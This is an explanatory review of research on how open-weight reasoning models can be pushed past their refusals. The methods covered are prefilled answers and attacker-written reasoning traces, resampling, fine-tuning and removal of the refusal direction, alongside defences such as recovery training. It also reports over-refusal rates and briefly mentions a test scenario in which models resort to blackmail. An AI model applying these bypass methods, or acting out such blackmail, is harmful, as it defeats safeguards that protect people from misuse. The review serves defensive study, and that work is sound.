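# Safeguards for open-weight models when the attacker writes the reasoning

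## What an attacker with the weights controls

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Companies that run a model on their own servers also add protections outside the model, but these don't constrain someone who has the weights. That person can write the start of the model's answer, write part of the reasoning that comes before it, generate as many answers as they like and edit the weights. Researchers study which protections still work against such an attacker and how much effort it takes to break them.

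In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) obtained harmful answers from all 50 open-weight models they tested, which came from six providers.

### How a language model continues text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and passes the longer sequence back to the model, repeating this until the answer is complete. At each step, the model computes P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), the probability of token t given the request x and every token already in the answer.

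Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running open-weight models, explains that the library turns the list of messages in a conversation into one long token sequence, with control tokens to mark who is speaking. The control tokens that mark the start of the model's turn are called the assistant header. Without them, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

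Reasoning models work through the request in a reasoning trace, which they write after the header and before the final answer. The trace is part of the sequence the model is continuing, so every token of the answer depends on it.

A prefill is text that someone places in the model's own turn, which the model then continues as if it had written it. Hugging Face offers prefilling as a standard feature, for the answer or for the reasoning trace, and recommends it for getting replies in a fixed data format. An attacker uses it to steer the model towards compliance. When the inserted text is reasoning that does this, the result is a hostile trace, meaning a reasoning trace that an attacker has written in whole or in part.

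### Why inserted words pass for the model's own

The token sequence doesn't record who wrote each token. If an attacker supplies the first ten tokens of an answer, the model computes the eleventh from the same input it would have had if it had generated those ten itself. The model could detect the insertion only from the text, for instance because the wording is unlikely for that model.

Pretraining gives a model no reason to learn to tell its own text from someone else's. As Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out, a model in pretraining only predicts text from other sources and never encounters the consequences of its own output. Later training partly changes this. *From Simulation to Enaction*, their paper, reports that entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, was three to four times lower when chat models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere.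 The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In one 32-billion-parameter model with published training stages, it first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and then only inside the assistant's turn. Large chat models therefore carry a statistical trace of whether they wrote the text, but that trace need not lead to a refusal.

Other cues are easy to imitate. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, 2026)

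 distinguishes two of them: the content and style of a message, and the marker tokens around it. Fake content combined with fake markers generally fools the models. A prefill needs no fake markers, because it sits inside a genuine assistant turn. Style may matter more than the markers in any case. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports an experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. Untagged text in an assistant's style produced the same internal representation as text inside assistant tags, and where style and tags conflicted, style prevailed.

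Direct questioning produces similar results. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They then asked the model whether it had written the text. Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model, flagged 9–35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged its own text. When the insertion was the start of the answer, the model flagged it but still went along with it in 28% of cases.

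In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on harmful requests. When a prefill had changed a model's safety behaviour, the models claimed on average 25.3% of the resulting answers as intended. Training them to self-report correctly made prefill attacks more successful on most models. The models were also asked about their answers after giving them, when an attacker would already have the harmful text, so even perfect recognition would not prevent the attack.

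### Hosted and downloaded models

A company that hosts a model decides what users may send and what they get back. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5 runs safety classifiers on requests and during generation, rejects prefills with an error, and never returns its raw reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any change to the default sampling settings. On Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, users receive the reasoning only in encrypted form, and the service returns an error if they send it back after altering the earlier conversation. Anthropic introduced that check to stop rivals from training models on Claude's reasoning, but it also limits how users can change the context around a reasoning trace. These restrictions are fairly new. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide to earlier models,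 recommended prefilling to customers.

A host can also withdraw a model. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users when the US government placed export controls on them on June 12, 2026, and restored access on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). No developer can do this with downloaded weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI rolled back a faulty update of its hosted GPT-4o in 2025 but could not recall its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads.

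Some developers publish filters alongside the weights. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute classes these filters as scaffolding, which users can trivially disable, and distinguishes them from safeguards inside the model. Filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and honest businesses can build on them. But a determined user can disable them, leaving only the safeguards in the weights, which the user can also change.

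### Three kinds of control

The attacker's powers fall into three groups, and a safeguard that withstands one may do nothing against another.

An attacker can write text in the model's turn, supplying the start of the answer, part of the reasoning trace, or both. This leaves the developer's weights unchanged, so a safeguard trained into the model is still present and can in principle respond to the inserted text.

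An attacker who runs the model controls how its outputs are sampled. The model produces probabilities for the next token, and the attacker's software uses them to pick one. The attacker can make unlikely tokens more likely, or ask the same question many times and keep an answer that complies. With enough attempts, even a model that almost always refuses will eventually comply.

**Changing weights or activations.** Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. An attacker can alter them while the model runs, or alter the weights that produce them. The most familiar method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. These attacks target the safeguard itself, and its strength is measured by its tamper resistance, the amount of effort needed to remove it. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data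 can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can aim only to make removal difficult.

| Family of safeguards | Control it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples that recover from a bad start | Inserted text, and to some degree sampling | Changes to the weights |
| Training the model to settle a refusal before it reasons | Inserted text, above all hostile traces | Changes to the weights |
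| Re-checking the answer during generation | Inserted text and unlucky samples | Users who run the model without the check |
| Training refusal to survive the loss of its main internal direction | Edits to activations or weights | Fine-tuning, unless the method also covers it |
| Training or data filtering against harmful fine-tuning | Changes to the weights | Inserted text, where the model still has the harmful knowledge |

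An attacker who can edit the weights can also write text and resample, and can use all three methods together. Success against one method does not show that a safeguard will hold when the attacker switches to another.

### Shallow alignment

Much of the work on these safeguards starts from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. They called this shallow safety alignment.

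The first evidence came from models without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to as low as 2.1%. Ordinary text rarely follows a refusal with harmful instructions, so even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing once it has started. Safety training can therefore appear to work even if it teaches a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

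To see whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, they compared safety-trained models with their base versions on a set of harmful answers. At each token they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the safety-trained models predicted the continuation much as the base models did.

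Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data and the reward. People who write example answers do not write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes a model for answers it produces itself. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

The finding applies to all three kinds of control: inserting text, resampling and fine-tuning. As the researchers inserted more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. Resampling can succeed if a single sample omits the refusal phrase. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first tokens most, and six update steps raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers proposed training on answers that begin harmfully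 and then turn to refusal, which improved resistance to inserted text and resampling.

The 2024 experiments used models without reasoning traces. In a reasoning model, the first tokens of the turn belong to the trace, and the answer may begin thousands of tokens later. The experiments therefore could not settle where the refusal forms in such a model or whether a hostile trace can affect it.

### The refusal direction

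A second finding of 2024 concerns the inside of the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, a stretch that includes the assistant header. For a given layer and token position, let μ be the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν the mean over the harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, scaled to length one:

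r = μ − ν,  r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Each layer and position yields a candidate direction, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate test instructions while disturbing other behaviour least. In 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, suppressing this one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

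Direction removal, also called abliteration, means editing a model so that it can no longer use the refusal direction. It needs no harmful training examples, so it is a different threat from fine-tuning. It also damages more than refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the direction from six open-weight models, the models' ability to tell prefilled answers from their own fell to near zero.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, though the directions share a core. Removing one direction leaves some components of refusal in place, so defenders have some room to make refusal depend on more than the part that is easiest to attack.

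### Measuring a safeguard

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, usually another language model, rates the answers to harmful requests, and the safety score is the share of those answers it rates safe. With one answer per request and the same judge, the two add up to 100%. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request.

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to each of two models. The first refuses everything, so its attack success rate is 0% and its safety score is 100%, but it is useless. The second gives harmful answers to 3 of the harmful requests and refuses 2 of the harmless ones, so its attack success rate is 3% and its safety score is 97%. The second is the model anyone would want to run, but only the over-refusal rates, 100% for the first and 2% for the second, show this.

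Real models vary widely on both measures. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models without any special attack. Some of its results on one benchmark appear below, under the invented model that always refuses.

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses (invented) | 0% | 100% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
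| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |

Airavata refused four harmless requests in ten and still gave harmful answers to more than one harmful request in ten. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. *SSP-Bench* (2026), however, reports that among the models it tested on its own prompts, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Its Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98–99% but answered only 78–84% of borderline harmless questions. This disagreement is a good reason to measure over-refusal every time rather than infer it from the safety score.

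Some researchers combine both errors into one number. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the F1 score, which rises when a method refuses harmful requests and falls when it refuses harmless ones. With 500 harmless and 313 harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score about 0.56 out of 1. This is a clear improvement on measuring safety alone, which would give that model a perfect score, but a single F1 score doesn't show which of the two errors a method makes.

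Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different judges to score responses. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed closely on over-refusal but diverged substantially on harmful compliance. The attack matters as much as the judge. A low rate is weak evidence unless the testers used an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, and let the attacker do everything that the weights allow. After direction removal, Arditi and colleagues measured an attack success rate on Llama-2-7B of 22.6% with the developer's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and 79.9% without it. Anyone running the model can delete that prompt.

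## Internal measurements: when a reasoning model decides to refuse

The work on shallow alignment did not establish when a reasoning model decides to refuse. If it decides before the trace begins, a hostile trace might change little, but if the trace determines the decision, whoever writes the trace controls the answer. Researchers have looked for evidence inside open-weight models, and some of their results appear to contradict each other.

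### Probing, resampling and intervention

To build a probe, researchers run a model on many requests, record its activations at a chosen token and note which requests it went on to refuse. They then fit a classifier, usually logistic regression:

P(refusal | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the probe predicts refusal on requests it wasn't fitted to, the activation contains information about the outcome, but the model may not use that information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a text-based maze. In three failures examined in the paper, gpt-oss-20b chose a direction even though, when asked, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way.

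Resampling tests whether the outcome depends on the text of the reasoning trace. Researchers keep the first part of a trace, let the model write the rest many times and count how often it refuses. Then they keep a different part and compare the refusal rates. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Branches* that a single trace can't reveal this dependence, because the model could have written many other traces for the same request. In a fictional scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, they found that sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, although someone reading one trace might have taken them for the motive.

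Interventions test for causes by changing the activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues, for example, added or suppressed the refusal direction. Another option is to switch off a whole component. Either change can damage unrelated abilities, so researchers need to check what else has changed.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe that predicted whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the decision direction flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. A direction that predicts a decision well may therefore have a large effect on it or very little.

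### Predicting the outcome from the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. The main test set had 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past refusal training, and 2,885 harmless requests of the kind that models tend to refuse by mistake. The probe used an enlarged harmless set of 6,750 requests. Four safety classifiers read each final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

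The researchers measured the probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. At the first token of the trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, and 0.90 to 0.97 when the researchers pooled harmful and harmless requests. A second probe, given only the model's first word, did little better than chance. Probes at earlier positions found a signal that was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end, so the information seems to form as the model finishes reading.

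The probe shows that the outcome is predictable, but not that the trace is powerless to change it. To test that, Ri and colleagues had each model write eight traces per request. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then:

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If 95% of the answers are refusals, it is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. In all four models, the average was below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts. Eight answers chosen by coin flip would have averaged 0.875.

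The average can hide differences between requests. If just one answer in eight disagrees with the rest, the variance is 0.44. An average below 0.2 therefore means that more than half of the cut traces led to eight identical outcomes, while some of the others may have led to very mixed outcomes.

The text of a trace often suggests more deliberation than this. Three frontier models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch, and 71–92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. About three quarters of them occurred when at least 95% of the answers already had the same outcome. The few switches with a significant effect nearly always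 shifted the outcome in the direction of the text, so reasoning about safety sometimes works as intended.

For 70–97% of requests, the majority outcome was the same whether the model reasoned first or answered directly. Where reasoning made a difference, three of the models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. Ri and colleagues found much the same trade-off when they audited nine published defences. They tested only models of moderate size, and in these measurements the models wrote their own reasoning traces.

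### How the trace changes the outcome

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised May 2026) examines whether different traces for the same request lead to different outcomes, using 2,446 harmful and borderline requests and four models. Three of the models are distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of larger models: DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen3-8B. OpenAI trained the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, to reason about safety policies in its trace.

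For each request, each model wrote five traces and then five answers from each trace. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and specific compliance. The researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation among answers that shared a trace. If half the traces led only to refusals and the other half only to full compliance, the overall standard deviation would be 0.5 and the average within a trace would be 0.

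| Model | Standard deviation, all answers to a request | Standard deviation, answers sharing a trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this reduction comes from the arithmetic and would appear even if the trace had no influence. If one of the 25 answers complies by chance, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20, but the average standard deviation within traces is only 0.08.

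Individual requests give better evidence. One borderline request to gpt-oss-20b was for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. The researchers sampled ten answers from each of five traces. The average scores for the traces were 1.00, 0.95, 0, 0 and 0, and scores barely varied among answers from the same trace. The request was the same each time, so the differences between the averages must come from the traces.

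To find the decisive passage, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 requests of this kind for each of two models. They kept progressively more of the trace, one sentence at a time, and had the model finish it ten times at each step. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, perhaps because both models learned from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually over the trace. It differs from R1-Distill-Llama-8B in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation makes refusal depend on the opening.

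The researchers also removed the refusal direction. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, the average score rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and whether they computed the direction from the end of the request or from the trace. The activations therefore help cause refusal in reasoning models too. But the method was less reliable than in chat models without reasoning, and it typically reduced performance on maths and reasoning benchmarks by 5–30%. In gpt-oss-20b, one version left 40% of the outputs unfinished.

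### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed a refusal signal through the whole trace. They trained a probe on activations at the last token before the answer, using harmful requests the model had refused and harmless ones it had answered. The probe classified over 95% of validation examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the request and the trace, and called the resulting probability the refusal score.

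In poorly aligned models, the score rose during the trace and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that close the trace. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did relatively well on safety tests, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the trace short and made the model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

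Yin and colleagues interpret the high score before the drop as an intention to refuse that something later suppresses. But their probe's training examples differed in whether the request was harmful as well as in whether the model refused, so a high score may mean only that the model has recognized that the request was harmful.

*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) gives a reason to distinguish a model's safety concern from its decision to refuse. In a small test with medical requests, a safety concern appeared in the model's internal state while it was reading 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, and none of the 20 harmless ones. Signs of an explicit refusal mostly appeared only once the model began to answer. For some unsafe requests, the same concern appeared but the model did not go on to refuse.

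The evidence for the drop itself is stronger, because the drop occurs where the researchers trained the probe and because they could change it. They measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, raised or lowered the refusal score at that point. A few heads lowered it strongly. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The researchers don't consider this a practical fix, because the same heads may serve other tasks, the model can partly compensate for their loss, and existing software doesn't support such edits.

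Their second repair was to fine-tune two distilled models on 700 examples from a safety dataset of about 40,000. They chose the examples in which the refusal score fell most between the plateau and the end of the trace. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the second for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training examples | Attack success rate, direct requests | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test |
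|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| Full dataset | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
| 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

The 700 examples achieved most of the safety gain and reduced accuracy less than the full dataset did, though the full dataset gave lower attack success rates throughout. The results include no over-refusal rates. The tests used harmful requests, some of them disguised, but no traces written by an attacker, so they don't show whether the repair works against such traces.

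### Early decisions and replaced traces

The first-token probe and the trace experiments can both be right because they make different comparisons. Ri and colleagues ran the probe on one answer per request, so it had to separate requests that end in refusal from those that don't. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared several answers to the same request. If two runs share a request and a first token, their activations at that token are identical, so the probe must give both the same score even if their traces then diverge and one refuses while the other complies. Both results make sense if most requests have a predictable outcome and a minority could go either way.

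The refusal cliff is also consistent with a less prominent result from Ri and colleagues. At each point in the trace, they measured how far apart the activations of refusing and complying runs were, relative to the variation within each group. The two groups were well separated at the start and end but much less so in the middle. If most harmful requests produce a high refusal score in the middle of the trace, as Yin and colleagues found, that score is a weak predictor of which runs will end in refusal.

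*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the cliff. In the same two R1-distilled models and a larger one, the refusal signal dropped sharply at the first token of the trace. The paper measured this signal along directions taken from ordinary chat models of the same family, whereas Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the reasoning models themselves, so the two signals need not rise and fall together.

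Interventions suggest that the start of the trace matters. Forcing a single safety-related word there cut the attack success rate from 37% to 4% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49% to 20% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

None of these measurements covers a trace that the model didn't write. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Beyond a Single Direction*. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused, pushed the model's activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the trace.

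| Activations | Trace | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Pushed away from refusal | Rewritten under the same push | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten under the earlier push | 48% |

The original trace made the refusal harder to overturn. The push succeeded on 39% of the requests with that trace in place and on 70% without it. The last row is the most relevant to a hostile trace, because only the trace was different. With its weights and activations back to normal, the model still answered almost half of the requests it had previously refused, so a trace written under altered activations could produce much of their effect on its own. The experiment covers one distilled model, and that model, not an attacker, wrote the replacement traces.

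Evidence from outside safety supports the same conclusion. In the maze experiments, Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, and gpt-oss-20b's moves followed the transplanted reasoning. Editing activations during the reasoning gave only limited control, even where probes could read them well.

Foreign text doesn't always have this effect. Macar and colleagues inserted single sentences into reasoning traces to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or contexts, had small and unstable effects, and the models often ignored them or soon overrode them. Sentences that the model could plausibly have written at that point had much larger effects.

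In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, the same researchers gave a model a misleading hint, then inserted increasingly long portions of its reasoning into a version of the question without the hint. The wrong answer became more likely as they inserted more of the reasoning, usually without a jump at any one sentence. A long trace may therefore overcome a refusal even when a single sentence can't, and researchers who insert whole compliant traces into reasoning models report lower safety.

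The most likely explanation is that an early decision shapes the model's own trace, which then helps keep the answer consistent with that decision. Replacing the trace removes this influence and may push the answer the other way. The stability that Ri and colleagues measured therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who writes the reasoning.

### Where a safeguard could act

One option is to strengthen the decision at the start. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it begins to reason. Such a defence works against a hostile trace only if the early decision still controls the answer after pages of reasoning against it. High probe accuracy at the first token doesn't show that it does, so testers have to insert the trace and check the model's answer.

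Yang, Yu and colleagues also tried to intervene at the start, by training one artificial token and adding it to the end of the request. Attack success rates on direct harmful requests fell from 37.3% to 2.2% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 4.8% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but disguised requests still succeeded fairly often. Over-refusal roughly doubled in the Llama model, to 11.6%, and nearly tripled in the Qwen model, to 37.2%. A token trained in the same way but placed before the request didn't help.

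A defence could instead teach the model to reason well about safety. The 39% and 70% figures suggest that a model's own reasoning protects its refusals. But an attacker who writes the trace can leave that reasoning out, so the model also needs training to return to refusing after reasoning it didn't write.

The refusal cliff is a reason to check the model where the trace ends and the answer begins, after all of the attacker's reasoning. A single check there isn't enough if the attacker also prefills the start of the answer, because the model then continues from a point past the check. Some defences re-insert the assistant header during the answer and read a probe at those tokens. Like published filters, added tokens, probes and activation edits work only if the user leaves them in place.

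## Training experiments: recovering from hostile reasoning

Developers can't stop someone who has the weights from writing part of the model's turn, but they can train the model to recover, using example turns that begin with harmful text and end in a refusal. Researchers tried this on ordinary answers in 2024 and later extended it to reasoning traces.

### Refusing partway through an answer

Let h be a harmful answer to a request x, made up of the tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. Qi and colleagues write its probability as a product:

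P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Shallow alignment lowers only the first factor. In the extreme case, the second factor stays at 1, so the model always finishes a harmful answer that someone else has started.

Safety recovery examples reduce the second factor too. Each one consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal that breaks in at that point, often in mid-sentence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize this loss:

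α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

In the first term, r is the refusal. Only its tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to refuse after a harmful opening without learning to write one. The second term uses harmless requests x′ and the answers y′ that the model gave before this training, which preserves its other behaviour. The researchers set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 half the time, so that the model also practised refusing from the start, and to a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise.

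With only 256 harmful requests, this training had a large effect on attacks that leave the weights alone.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's general quality fell only slightly, with its win rate against an older model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. But every prefill in the test was shorter than the longest ones in training, so it is unclear how well recovery training works against much longer prefills. That question is tested in the experiments on re-checking the answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break the model's safeguards, though in several cases less completely than before.

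### Scripted corrections inside the trace

In a reasoning model, hostile reasoning can run for hundreds of words before the answer begins. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore train models to recover within the reasoning trace. They argue that earlier safety datasets contain only flawless reasoning, so a model trained on them does not learn how to repair a bad trace.

GPT-4o rated each step of each trace from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The average rose from below 1.5 in the early steps to above 4 at the end. The sample included only traces that started safely and led to a harmful answer, so some rise was certain. The ratings illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

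To build a training example, a stronger "teacher" model takes an existing safe trace with steps c₁ to cₙ and inserts two passages after step k:

c₁, …, cₖ, temptation, correction, cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ

For harmful requests, Zhu and colleagues use temptation-correction examples, in which the reasoning starts to justify helping, then identifies the mistake and returns to the refusal. For harmless requests, they use hesitation-correction examples, in which the reasoning wrongly treats the request as dangerous, then corrects the error and goes on to help. The final dataset has 800 temptation examples and 200 hesitation examples.

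The model then learns to reproduce the whole trace by ordinary fine-tuning. The loss includes the inserted lapse, unlike the loss for safety recovery examples, so the model practises writing the lapse as well as correcting it.

The main test used 150 traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had refused. The researchers had a strong model rewrite these traces so that they turned towards compliance, then had each tested model continue from them. The table also gives over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 are earlier methods that fine-tune on 1,000 and 15,000 examples of flawless safety reasoning, respectively.

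| Model and training | Attack success rate, hijacked traces | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 74.67% | 16.8% |
| with STAR-1 | 54.67% | 42.0% |
| with RealSafe-R1 | 14.67% | 66.4% |
| with AdvChain | 9.33% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 30.00% | 10.8% |
| with STAR-1 | 12.67% | 26.8% |
| with AdvChain | 8.67% | 12.5% |

RealSafe-R1 came close to AdvChain's protection on hijacked traces, but it refused two thirds of the harmless requests. AdvChain's best result is that it achieved this protection with almost no extra over-refusal. Models trained with it stayed within two points of the original models' scores on mathematics and coding tests. A larger share of temptation examples in the mix gave more protection, and a larger share of hesitation examples gave less over-refusal.

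However, the attack closely resembles the training, because in both a strong model inserts a turn towards compliance into a previously safe trace. STAR-1 and AdvChain also differ by only 6 traces out of 150 on Qwen3-4B. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples depend on the teacher model and may not cover every kind of violation.

### Borrowed reasoning

A scripted correction shows the model one way to recover from hostile reasoning. Reinforcement learning can instead reward any continuation that ends in a good response and leave the model to work out how to recover. RECAP, short for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling, takes this approach. Researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and IBM released it in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

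Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how a model's answer to a harmful request changes when it has to continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. They used the 313 direct harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and GPT-4o judged the final answers. The table gives safety scores.

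| Model continuing the trace | Its own reasoning | Opening from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Opening from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

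R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost more than half of its safety score when the weakest model wrote the opening of its reasoning. It then scored below the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, so its larger size did not protect it. Qwen3-4B was safer than either model that supplied reasoning, but it became less safe when given reasoning from either one.

Only the trace differed between columns, which supports the suspicion that a model's early decision to refuse can give way when someone else supplies the reasoning. The borrowed trace was a small, poorly safety-trained model's usual reasoning about such requests. It wasn't designed as an attack, and an attacker could write something more persuasive.

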